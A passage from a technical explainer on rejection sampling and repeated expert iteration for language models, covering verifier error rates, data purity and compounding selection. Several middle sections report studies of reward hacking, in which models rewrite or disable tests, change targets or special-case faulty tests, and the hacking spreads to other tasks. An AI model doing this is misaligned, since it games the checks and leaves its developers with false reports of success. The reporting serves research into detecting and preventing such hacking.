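In October 2026, Li and colleagues found no such correlation for image-and-text models: across several captioning and question-answering tests, a reward model's benchmark accuracy didn't predict how much it improved best-of-16. On hard questions where the most common answer was often wrong, their 2-billion-parameter reward model beat majority voting by 10.8 points and their 8-billion-parameter one by 7.2, although the larger model had scored higher on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for image-and-text reward models. They compared only a handful of scorers, most of them built in the same way,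 so their result doesn't contradict the correlation across 113 text models. It shows that a benchmark can fail to rank a few similar scorers correctly.

The reward model gave better results after it was retrained to prefer correct answers over mistakes, using answers sampled from the same model whose outputs it would rank. Automatic checks labeled the answers. Selecting captions with the retrained version reduced a standard measure of invented objects by 5.1 points compared with the captioning model's default captions. But the retrained version scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, while the two earlier versions scored 66.9% and 68.2%. For rejection sampling, a few hundred of the model's own answers with trusted labels may therefore be a better test of a reward model than its leaderboard rank.

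## Correct results reached in the wrong way

A pass/fail filter checks only the outcome of an attempt, but fine-tuning trains the model on the whole attempt. If a model writes forty lines of muddled algebra followed by the right number, a verifier that compares final answers passes the solution, and the model then trains on all forty lines. If a programming agent breaks a file, repairs it and passes the tests, the model trains on both the mistake and the repair.

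Some of these solutions are lucky guesses or contain mistakes that cancel out. Others are reward hacks, in which the model exploits a flaw in the scorer, for instance by rewriting the tests that check its program.

### The purity of the kept data

Call a completion sound if it does the task in the way the developer intended, and let p be the share of sound completions among a model's answers to one prompt. The verifier passes an unsound completion with probability α, its false-positive rate, and rejects a sound one with probability β, its false-negative rate. Of all the samples, a share p(1 − β) is then sound and kept, while a share (1 − p)α is unsound and kept. The purity of the kept data, meaning the share of it that is sound, is

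$$\text{purity} = \frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

It is easier to see what the filter does when the formula is written as odds:

$$\frac{\text{purity}}{1-\text{purity}} = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is sound by the same factor for every prompt. If the filter passes 2% of unsound answers (α = 2%) and rejects no sound ones (β = 0), the factor is 50. When the odds start at nine to one, nearly all the kept answers are sound. But if the model gives a sound answer once in 200 tries, the odds start at 1 to 199 and rise to 50 to 199, so only a fifth of the kept answers are sound.

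This makes extra sampling on hard problems risky. The table takes one problem from each of four difficulty levels and compares two training sets of 160 passing answers. One comes from the same number of tries at every problem, the other from sampling each problem until it has 40 passing answers:

| Chance of a sound answer per try | Purity | Unsound examples, same number of tries | Unsound examples, 40 passing answers each |
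|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.8% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 72% | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.005 | 20% | 2.1 | 32.0 |
| Total | | 5.4 (3%) | 43.9 (27%) |

With the same verifier, balancing the data by difficulty raises the share of unsound answers from 3% to 27%. Setting each problem's target in proportion to its fail rate would raise it to 42%. False positives also make the hardest problem look about five times easier than it is, because 2.5% of answers pass but only 0.5% are sound. A developer who sees a pass rate close to the verifier's false-positive rate can't tell whether the model solves the problem at all.

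The difficulty-balanced data that Tong and colleagues collected still improved MATH scores. Reaching the right final answer to a competition problem by accident is unlikely, so α was probably well below 2% there. Accidental successes are much more common with multiple-choice questions and thin test suites.

Drawing more samples can't fix low purity. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove this for best-of-N with a scorer that only passes or fails answers. As N grows, the chance of picking a truly correct answer approaches p/[p + (1 − p)α], which is the purity formula with β = 0. If there are no false positives, that chance approaches 1 even if the scorer rejects many correct answers. They conclude that false positives limit the chance of picking a correct answer, while false negatives only slow the search.

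The asymmetry is weaker when both errors occur together. With α = 2% and p = 0.05, raising β from 0 to 50% lowers purity from 72% to 57%, because the same number of false positives is then mixed with half as many sound answers.

A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it passes every sound answer and a tenth of the unsound ones, it multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is sound by another 10, which raises purity from 20% to 72% on the hardest problem in the table. Running more tests of the same kind may help far less. For example, a program that has disabled the test file passes every test in it.

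### Right answers with bad reasoning

Flawed reasoning survives a filter more often on some tasks than on others. Zelikman and colleagues found that on multi-digit addition, a mistake in the model's working almost always led to a wrong answer, so rejecting wrong answers also removed nearly all the flawed working. Their commonsense questions had five options, so a model that reasons badly still has about a 20% chance of being right. Simple tricks such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question raise that to about 30%.

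At α = 20%, the filter multiplies the odds that an explanation is sound by only 5. If a fifth of the model's explanations are sound, about 44% of the explanations the filter keeps are unsound.

Rationalization, which means giving the model the correct answer to a question it failed, weakens the check further. Nearly any explanation can end in an answer the model already has, so α is close to 1 and the explanations that pass the filter are about as good as the unfiltered ones.

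Rationalization still raised accuracy on the commonsense questions from 68.8% to 72.5%, and it supplied explanations for 8.5% of the training questions. It raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics by only 0.6 points. Imperfect explanations of hard questions can evidently be useful, at least when they are a small part of the data.

Zelikman and colleagues found that some correct answers came with explanations that were on topic but gave no argument for the answer. Other explanations asserted that the answer had the property in the question without saying why. Crowdworkers who compared explanations of correctly answered questions were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's above the original model's. This suggests that training improved the explanations on average, but the workers judged which explanation was more convincing rather than checking the logic.

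When sampling at a higher temperature, more of the correct answers came with incorrect reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 to collect more correct answers, and consistently got worse models than with their usual low-temperature sampling. On addition, the written working eventually became meaningless and the model stopped improving. Other methods that use higher temperatures to increase variety therefore depend on a check that catches bad reasoning.

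An alternative is to score each step of a solution separately with a process reward model, but the models that Agrawal and colleagues compared were lenient or unreliable. One from the Qwen family accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of wrong ones, so its acceptance of a step multiplied the odds that the step was correct by only 1.4. GenPRM-7B accepted 26% of wrong steps but rejected nearly half of the correct ones, so its acceptance multiplied those odds by only 2.

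Agrawal and colleagues trace the leniency to the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used dataset of math solutions labeled step by step, 73% of the steps are correct but only 14% of the complete solutions are. A scorer trained on mostly correct steps learns to accept steps that look plausible. They trained their own scorer to rank a correct step above a wrong one that follows the same earlier steps, and reduced the share of wrong steps accepted from 69% to 47%.

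### Keeping the good steps of failed runs

The same figures show that a failed solution usually contains a lot of correct work, which ordinary filtering discards. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) recover this work by choosing which steps the model should imitate.

They started from 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs of a programming agent. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, read each run without knowing whether it had succeeded and labeled every step as good, unnecessary or harmful. Each step then got a weight w in the loss:

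$$L = -\sum_{t} w_t \log p_\theta(\text{step}_t \mid \text{task and all earlier steps}).$$

The weight is 0 for a harmful step in a failed run and 1 for everything else. The harmful step stays in the model's context, so the model trains on the recovery but not on the mistake. Developers already mask tool output the same way, so the method needs little new code. Labeling 5,000 runs cost $660.

Slinko and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on different versions of the data and tested each resulting model seven times on SWE-bench Verified:

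| Training data | Issues solved | Pass@7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | – |
| Failed runs only | 27.7% | 42.2% |
| All runs | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Successful runs only (ordinary filtering) | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| All runs, harmful steps masked in failed ones | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| All runs, harmful steps masked everywhere | 29.4% | 41.2% |

Ordinary filtering gains 2.4 points over training on all runs, and step rejection gains 3.7. Step rejection's advantage of 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3) is modest, since Slinko and colleagues also report that two models trained with different random seeds can differ by about 1.1 points. The equal pass@7 scores suggest that the masked data made the model more reliable on issues it could already solve but did not help it solve new ones.

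The second row is arguably the most surprising, because training only on failures raised the score from 7% to almost 28%. Most of the benefit therefore came from imitating how a stronger agent works, whether or not that agent succeeded. Filtering on outcomes added only about three points.

The labeling model also marked 4.1% of the steps in successful runs as harmful, compared with 7.1% in failed runs. The true figures are probably higher, because on 444 steps that people had also labeled, the model found only 28% of the harmful steps, while 60% of the steps it marked were harmful. If those rates hold for the whole collection, about 9% of the steps in successful runs and 15% in failed runs were harmful.

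Yet also masking the marked steps in successful runs lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%. One likely reason is that the instructions defined harm as moving away from the shortest path to a fix, which includes opening files that turn out to be irrelevant. An agent has to open some irrelevant files to find a bug. Because 40% of the marks were wrong, masking may also have removed useful steps from the best data in the set. A weak step checker can apparently improve failed runs, where errors are more common, and still damage successful ones.

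### A small share of hacked solutions

Reward hacks are harder to measure because the developer needs a trustworthy check to find where the ordinary one failed. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task with both checks. The model must combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes the expression in one file, and a second file tests it. The model can edit both files, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the target, or making the test always return "True". A separate program checks the expression against the original problem.

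Of about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini, the 15,599 that passed the test were kept. About 190 of these (1.2%) were hacks that the model had resorted to when it couldn't find a real solution.

The 98.8% purity is due more to o4-mini's high solve rate than to the filter's accuracy. If the total was exactly 16,000, only about 590 attempts failed to solve the problem, and the test passed roughly a third of those. At the same false-positive rate, a model that solved half of the problems would have produced a training set that was about a quarter hacks.

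Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the kept attempts, then continued with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. Right after fine-tuning, the models almost never hacked, so a developer who measured the hacking rate at that point would have found nothing wrong. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 96%. Without the fine-tuning, the same model did not learn to hack during reinforcement learning. The hacking rate for Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero with or without the fine-tuning.

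That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hacks, because the models without them had no fine-tuning. In a better-controlled second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on sets of exactly 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. The more hacks a set contained, the earlier hacking started in reinforcement learning. For Llama-3.2-3B, hacking ended near 80% in all three versions. For the two Qwen models, it leveled off at about 19% and 40% in the 5% versions, and at between 45% and 52% in the others.

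When the fine-tuned Qwen model hacked, it nearly always rewrote the test, while a smaller model that had discovered hacking through reinforcement learning alone always changed the target. The few examples in the training data thus seem to have both made hacking more likely and taught the Qwen model a specific method.

### Hacks that carry over to other tasks

Rejection sampling can also reinforce hacking even when the model has no stronger model to copy. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, a LessWrong post, reports an experiment that used expert iteration on tasks with deliberately faulty scoring.

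Four training datasets rewarded relatively minor faults. In one, a user states an opinion and asks whether the model shares it, and the model scores a point for agreeing. Four other datasets, kept out of training, gave the model chances to commit more serious ones. In a code selection task, one of the tests is wrong, and the model must choose between a proper solution that fails this test and a string of if-statements that passes every test. In another task, the model sorts a person's email and can hide a message that complains about the model.

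The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, first fine-tuned to reason in a private scratchpad before answering. In each of 15 rounds, it answered prompts from the training datasets five times each, and the best-scoring answers, 100 from each dataset, went into the next fine-tuning set. That set also included the scratchpad text, which did not affect the scores.

On the four held-out datasets, the average rate of hacking rose 2.6-fold. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on the email task to 19 on code selection. GPT-4 Turbo compared samples of the model's reasoning from before and after training, and found that the later reasoning more often addressed what the user believed and how a grader would judge the answer. Such reasoning is useful for exploiting many different scorers, which may be why the behavior spread.

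The experiment shows that selection on a few faulty scorers can affect unrelated tasks, but the conditions favored this result because every training prompt was exploitable and the tasks were simple multiple-choice questions. In the discussion under the post, the reply to a question about larger models described the effect's importance in real training as very uncertain.

In later studies, how far reward hacking spreads beyond the training tasks depends on the model. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training on minor hacks raised successful hacking on tasks with serious consequences from 28% to 78%, and that the effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4.1-mini. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which makes it easier for hacking to spread between them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with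 26 kinds of exploit. After fine-tuning on some exploits, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models used other exploits much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. The Qwen models improved significantly at untrained exploits only when the prompt asked them to hack.

### Learning to hack from honest answers

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) describes a case in which removing every hack from the training data was not a complete solution to reward hacking.

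GPT-4o-mini received coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model was instructed to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for the incorrect ones, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. With this instruction, 28% of its answers were hacks, meaning the code contained a special case for at least one test.

Azarbal and colleagues then sampled ten answers per problem and selected one that wasn't a hack. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers checked many of them by hand. This left 146 examples of reasoning followed by honest code. They fine-tuned the model on these examples in two ways:

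| Instruction during sampling | Instruction during training | Hacking on new problems of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages hacking | Same instruction | Fell |
| Encourages hacking | Removed | Rose significantly |

The completions were identical and all honest. When the training prompt left out the instruction, the model still hacked almost as much as a model trained only on hacks with the instruction included. The model trained on hacks without the instruction hacked the most.

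Removing the hacks changed the final answers in the data but had much less effect on the reasoning. Half of the kept completions mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. In one, the model planned a function to return the largest of three numbers, considered returning the first number to satisfy the faulty test, and then wrote correct code. Such thoughts are a response to the instruction in the prompt, so training without that instruction teaches the model to have them unprompted.

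Azarbal and colleagues considered two explanations, this reinforcement of reasoning about tests and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that doesn't visibly express it. Subliminal learning works mainly when the model that wrote the data and the model being trained share a base model, so to tell the explanations apart, they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's completions.

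Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. But in every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it, so the effect can't be purely subliminal. It was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so subliminal learning may have added to it there.

Several commenters suggested a simple explanation that fits the drop in the GPT-4.1 models. In this account, a model that is usually honest learns little from an honest answer, so the unusual reasoning influences it more. A model that often hacks already reasons about hacking, so the honest outcome is the part that is new to it.

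Commenters also raised several objections:

- Some problems lend themselves to hacking more than others, and removing hacks might leave mostly problems where the model talks about hacking but has little reason to do it. Azarbal and colleagues replied that choosing from ten samples often gave them an honest answer even to the problems that invited hacking. This reduces the concern but doesn't eliminate it.
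- The judge might have missed some hacks. The researchers had found and removed two or three that it overlooked. They had also seen the same effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge.
- The comparison with training on hacks is misleading, because that model trained with the instruction in place and could learn to hack only when told to. This objection seems right, but it leaves the main comparison intact, since both models there trained on the same honest completions.
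- The result is unsurprising, because training without a prompt is a known way to make its effect permanent. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that the direction was to be expected. What surprised them was that it outweighed training in which every final answer was honest.

The most useful experiment still missing is training on the code alone, with the reasoning deleted. If hacking no longer rose, the written reasoning would be responsible. Azarbal and colleagues agreed this would be valuable. They don't believe the mechanism explains why leading models hack today, and they confirmed it only on this kind of coding problem.

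Rejection sampling often uses one prompt for sampling and another for training. Rationalization adds the correct answer to the sampling prompt, and other methods add hints or planned approaches. Any effect the extra text has on the reasoning stays in the training data unless the developer filters the reasoning too.

### Discarding flagged answers or penalizing them

*Steering RL Training* compares runs that exclude hacked answers from training, as rejection sampling does, with runs that penalize them. The model worked on coding problems where it could overwrite the function that tested its code, and a monitor flagged the hacks.

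With a monitor that was always right, discarding the flagged answers left a hacking rate of 0.9%, and penalizing them left about 0%. When flagged answers were discarded, some of the remaining answers solved the problem correctly but also overwrote the test function. The monitor didn't count these as hacks, so they stayed in training, and the habit grew even though every actual hack had been removed. A developer using rejection sampling could address this by discarding any answer that modifies the tests, whether or not its solution is correct.

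The gap between discarding and penalizing flagged answers was larger with imperfect monitors. Across these monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four runs that discarded flagged answers and in one that penalized them. At equal monitor accuracy, coding scores were about 2.3% lower with penalties than with discarding. Wrongly penalizing an answer trains the model away from good code, while wrongly discarding it only makes the batch smaller.

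## What changes when the cycle is repeated

In expert iteration, each round selects from answers that earlier selection has already shifted. If the scorer stays the same and the model imitates the selected answers exactly, the combined effect has a simple form. As before, F is an answer's percentile among the starting model's answers to a prompt. The best of n answers ranks below F only if all n do, which has probability $F^n$. After exact imitation, the model's single answers follow this distribution, so the best of n new answers ranks below F with probability $(F^n)^n$. After t rounds, the probability is

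$$F^{\,n^t},$$

which is what one round of best-of-$n^t$ would give. Three rounds of best-of-4 therefore select as hard as best-of-64, with 12 samples per prompt instead of 64.

This saving is a good reason to repeat the cycle, but it applies to every trait the scorer favors. Suppose again that 10% of answers have a trait that the scorer always ranks first. Best-of-4 raises that share to 34% in the first round, 81% in the second and 99.9% in the third. The effects of weaker preferences also build up. In the earlier length example, the average answer grows from 200 words to 256 over three rounds.

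Real training departs from this calculation. Fine-tuning on a few answers per prompt rarely imitates them exactly. If each round moves the model only halfway toward the selected data, the trait reaches 22%, 43% and 66% over three rounds, so it grows more slowly but still grows. If developers bring in new prompts, improvements specific to one prompt can't accumulate, but traits that appear across many prompts still can. If they retrain the scorer between rounds, only the preferences shared by the old and new versions keep compounding.

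### When the scorer only leans one way

Best-of-n always keeps the top-scoring answer, while people who choose among several outputs are less consistent. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when a model trains repeatedly on such choices. Their example is image generators that offer four pictures per request. Users save their favorite, and some of the saved pictures end up in later training sets. In the mathematical version, a user who sees K outputs picks $x_k$ with probability

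$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}.$$

When K is very large, one round multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r(x)}$, apart from a constant. After t rounds, the model's distribution is proportional to

$$p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting distribution. This is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1/t, so every additional round has the effect of a weaker penalty. An output type with a reward advantage of just 0.2 becomes 1.22 times as common, relative to the alternatives, in one round and 7.4 times as common in ten. If it started at 10% of the outputs, it ends at 45%.

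After $t$ rounds of best-of-n, the implied reward is $(n^t - 1)\log F$. The strength of selection therefore grows roughly $n$-fold each round, whereas with the softer choice it grows by a fixed amount.

For any K of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises in each round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward the starting model can reach. Progress depends on how much the rewards still vary, and it ends when every output has the maximum reward. Outputs that tie for the maximum keep their original proportions. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit any distribution, so it leaves out the accidental losses of variety described earlier.

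Their experiments used a small image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes such as airplanes and cats. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images, selected 2,500 and retrained on those. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the image showed an airplane, the generator ended up making almost only airplanes. In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This reward wasn't meant to favor any class, but the class proportions became more uneven with every round, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others and repeated selection amplified that difference.

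### Why pass/fail selection levels off

If a verifier selects the answers and the model learns to imitate them exactly, then after one round every answer the model gives to a training problem passes. A second round therefore removes nothing, and unsound answers that the verifier accepts remain as common as they were after the first.

In practice, models do improve after the first round, mainly because training on some problems helps with others. If a problem has a success rate of 0.5%, there is only an 8% chance that 16 samples contain a correct answer. If training on other problems raises the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 56% in the next round. Later rounds can keep helping as long as each new model solves problems the last one couldn't.

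Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long this lasts. They drew 96 solutions to each GSM8K training question from Llama 2 models, removed wrong ones and duplicates, fine-tuned on the rest, and repeated until accuracy stopped rising. Starting from models already fine-tuned on human-written solutions, accuracy leveled off after two rounds. Starting from pretrained models with two worked examples in the prompt, it took four or five. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly on the first try, with the best of several PPO variants for comparison:

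| Starting point | Size | Before | Expert iteration | Best PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | 7B | 41 | 48 | 46 |
| | 13B | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| Pretrained | 7B | 5 | 31 | 32 |
| | 13B | 3 | 40 | 41 |

The two methods performed similarly on GSM8K. On SVAMP, an easier set of word problems, expert iteration did much better when training started from the pretrained model, scoring 58% against 44% with the smaller model and 69% against 51% with the larger.

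Expert iteration also raised the fine-tuned 7B model's pass@96 from 72% to 80%. But half of this gain may only recover what the model lost in the second half of supervised training, since stopping that training halfway gave a pass@96 of 76%. Havrilla and colleagues conclude that neither method explores much beyond what the model learned in pretraining, and they think this explains why both level off so soon.

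Several rounds can still use samples better than one large round. In Singh and colleagues' experiments with Google's PaLM 2-L, accuracy on MATH reached 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem gave 40.3%. The advantage is small, and their runs varied enough that, in one case, training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly worse model than training on 2,000.

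On programming problems, the second round lowered test accuracy on both APPS and HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, even though accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since their APPS training set has only about a third as many problems as MATH. If that is right, the number of different problems limits how many rounds are useful.

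### The problems that later rounds leave out

Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, looked for the cause of the plateau. They ran the cycle on GSM8K with four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and varied the number of samples per problem. With enough samples, the largest gain came in the first round and progress stopped after the third. With only one or two samples per problem, three of the four models fell below their level after initial training on the dataset's own worked solutions. They count that initial training as the first round, so part of the large first gain may have come from human-written solutions rather than from selection.

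Ding and colleagues compared the data a model generated for itself with the original solutions. The generated set contained fewer hard problems, and its solutions were shorter and more predictable to a language model. They call this "tail narrowing", because the rare and difficult examples at the edge of the distribution disappear, and they argue that it gets worse with each round. But this comparison doesn't test whether it gets worse, because it doesn't compare successive rounds. It also doesn't separate the loss of hard problems from the tendency of a model's text to be more predictable to another model than human writing is, even on the same problems.

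A more direct test of the cause was to restore the missing problems by adding a problem's reference solution to the training data whenever all its samples were wrong. This improved results for all four models and reduced the decline at one or two samples per problem. The improvement supports the view that missing problems hold the model back, but the repaired datasets were also larger and contained more human-written text. Adding the same number of reference solutions for problems the model had already solved would have separated these explanations.

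Reference solutions can also serve as hints, so that the model still writes the training data itself. In their main experiment, Ding and colleagues ran four rounds on GSM8K, MATH and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, drawing eight samples per problem in each round. If fewer than half were correct, they sampled again with one of four kinds of help:

- the final answer
- the full worked solution
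- feedback on a failed attempt from Llama3-70B-Instruct, a stronger model
- the opening steps of the solution, with more steps revealed as attempts kept failing

The opening steps worked best for three of the four models. The table compares them with ordinary sampling and with extra tries without hints, by average accuracy in percent on the three test sets:

| Model | Human solutions only | Eight samples | Up to 128 extra tries on hard problems | Opening steps as hints |
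|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 21.0 | 21.5 | 23.8 | 25.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 37.3 | 36.9 | 37.6 | 41.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.3 | 25.2 | 28.3 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 50.0 | 52.2 | 52.4 | 55.0 |

Four rounds of ordinary sampling barely helped two of the models and left the other two performing worse than they did with the human solutions alone. Hints beat 128 extra tries by 2 to 4 points, with a quarter to a third as many samples in total.

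Coverage doesn't explain this advantage, because both methods solved a similar share of the training problems, between about 80% and 94% depending on the model. Showing models the full solution raised coverage above 99%, but accuracy was 1.3 to 2.5 points lower than when they were shown the opening steps. Models that saw the full solution tended to skip steps, so more of the hard problems entered the training set with incomplete reasoning.

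### When a model's own successes make it worse

Pan and colleagues had a much worse result with programming agents. They first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 491 successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it solved 15.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Lite. They then had this model attempt each SWE-Gym task six times and kept the 868 attempts that passed the tests. When they trained the original Qwen model on both sets, it solved only 8.7%.

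With 300 test tasks, a drop of this size is unlikely to be chance. The cause is probably the new data, which made up 64% of the combined set. Repeated fine-tuning can't have damaged the weights, because training restarted from the original model. A model that solves one test task in seven is likely to succeed mostly on easy training tasks. This model also repeated the same action three times in a row in 18% of its test attempts. Some of its successful trajectories may have contained such loops, and a test of the final code wouldn't filter them out. Pan and colleagues didn't test these explanations, but they suggest that a stronger starting model or a more advanced reinforcement learning method might succeed.

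Pan and colleagues had modest success with MoatlessTools, a harness that leads the model through fixed stages and allows fewer actions. The share of tasks solved by a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 7.0% to 9.0% in the first round and to 10.0% in the second, which added three tasks. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 19.0% to 19.7% in the first round and did not improve in the second. They found that further rounds added almost nothing.

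### Restarting from the base model

At the start of each round, a developer can continue training the latest model or restart from the original model and train it on the latest data. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on programming problems. Accuracy on APPS was similar, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, which wasn't part of training. Havrilla and colleagues also describe restarting as crucial for the best results.

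Without restarts, side effects of training can build up in the weights. Mitchell continued training from the previous model in each of six rounds, using texts the model had written and no one had checked for correctness. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell from 72.9% to about 65%, with most of the loss in the first round. Scores on a general knowledge test and on GSM8K didn't fall significantly. The choice of filter didn't affect any of these scores, even though it strongly affected how varied the texts were.

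Restarting training from the original model doesn't remove the traits that earlier rounds selected, because the latest model still generates the new data. If 81% of the new examples contain a trait, the original model learns it from them. If training made a model imitate its data exactly, restarting would give the same result as continuing from the latest model.

A restart can make forgetting worse when the training data come only from the latest round. Meta restarted from its base model for every version of its chat model. Up to the third version, it used only samples from the version before. The models kept improving overall, but the third was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. *Llama 2* doesn't identify the cause. Perhaps few of the selected answers contained rhymes, so the restarted model had few examples to learn from.

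From then on, Meta added the best samples from all earlier rounds to the training data. *Llama 2* reports that this considerably improved performance and fixed the problem, but it gives no figures, and the researchers had noticed the loss by reading outputs. The change takes little extra work because the developer already has the old samples and their scores. If the scorer has changed, the old samples need to be scored again, or the training set will keep the old scorer's preferences.

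Singh and colleagues also limited each problem to ten solutions per round. They report no run without this limit, so its effect over several rounds is unknown.

### Mixing in original data

A stronger safeguard is to include data that selection hasn't touched, such as human-written answers or random samples from the starting model. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far a model can drift if every round includes a fixed share of such data. Let λ be the ratio of selected to original data. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), then after any number of rounds

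$$\text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) \le -\log\big(1 - \lambda(K-1)\big),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of the original data. The reason is that choosing one of K outputs makes any output at most K times as common. If selected data make up less than 1/K of the training set, mixing dilutes each increase faster than selection can build on it. With K = 4 and one-sixth of the data selected, the divergence stays below 0.92 nats.

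The same argument covers best-of-n, whose multiplier can't exceed n. But for best-of-16, selected answers would have to make up less than one-sixteenth of the training set, and most developers want far more than that. Smaller amounts of original data still help, as the trait example shows. The table assumes best-of-4, exact imitation, and original data in which 10% of answers have the trait:

| Share of original data in each round | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Long run |
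|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 81% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10% | 32% | 72% | 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 22% | 37% | 47% | 52% |

Mixing in original data limits how common the trait can become, but a 10% share leaves that limit very high. Even when half the data is original, the trait becomes five times as common as it was. Mixing limits good changes to the same degree, so it can't replace an accurate scorer.

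In Ferbach and colleagues' image experiment with the confidence reward, training data that were two-thirds real kept the class proportions roughly even, and the average reward still rose before leveling off. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) used the same image dataset to test what happens when an attacker manipulates the selection. Real data pulled the generator back toward the real distribution, but a limited amount wasn't enough to defend against the attack.

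The evidence from text is more limited. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, retrained small language models on their own output for ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the output with original text in each round reduced the decline in how well the models predicted real text. Splitting the data among several models, which then trained on their pooled output, had a larger effect. Because the outputs were not selected by score, the experiment tests protection against accumulated copying errors, not against a preference that compounds.

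### Retraining the scorer between rounds

It is best to fix a flawed scorer early, because a corrected scorer can still choose only among the answers in the pool. Suppose 10% of the original model's answers have a trait that the old scorer always ranks first and the new one always ranks last. After one round of best-of-4 with the old scorer, all four samples for a prompt have the trait only 1.4% of the time, so selecting with the new scorer nearly eliminates it. After two rounds, all four have it 44% of the time. After three, they have it 99.5% of the time, and the correction has almost no effect.

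An unchanged reward model can also become less accurate as the answers it ranks grow less like those it was trained on. For *Llama 2*, Meta collected new human preferences every week, and before each new round it gathered comparisons of answers from the latest chat models. The researchers warn that accuracy can otherwise degrade quickly. They don't compare this with rounds that used a frozen reward model, so it is unclear how much the retraining contributed.

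Pan and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a programming attempt had succeeded, then used it, only at inference, to choose among eight attempts by their fine-tuned agent. When this scorer was trained only on attempts by GPT-4o and Claude, the chosen attempts solved around 22% of SWE-bench Verified. Adding the agent's own attempts to the training data raised this to 27%. Training on the agent's attempts alone worked less well than training on the mixture. This suggests that developers should add new samples to the scorer's training data and keep the old ones.

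Some scorers stop working almost immediately. The standard deviation of scores across texts from Mitchell's token-entropy filter fell from 2.17 bits before training to 0.13 after one round. The filter was then giving all the texts nearly the same score, so its later selections were close to random. A developer can detect this by tracking the spread of scores from round to round.

Repeated rounds are riskier with a reward model than with a reliable verifier. Mitchell cites a 2025 proof by Yi and colleagues that training on verified synthetic data eventually converges on the verifier's biases unless the verifier is perfect. Havrilla and colleagues point out that PPO limits how far the model can move from its starting point, while expert iteration has no built-in limit. They suggest this is why PPO has done better in earlier work on human preferences. That explanation is plausible but unproven,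 and both RAFT and PPO eventually over-optimized in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

To check for over-optimization, Meta scored its chat models with a second reward model, trained on public preference data, and found no sign that its scores were diverging from those of Meta's own reward models. The researchers thought the repeated updates might be helping to prevent divergence. However, Meta's models had a smaller advantage over ChatGPT when GPT-4 judged the comparison than when Meta's own reward models did. The final version still won more than 60% of GPT-4's comparisons, so most of the improvement was probably real, but some of it may have been specific to the reward models that selected the training data.
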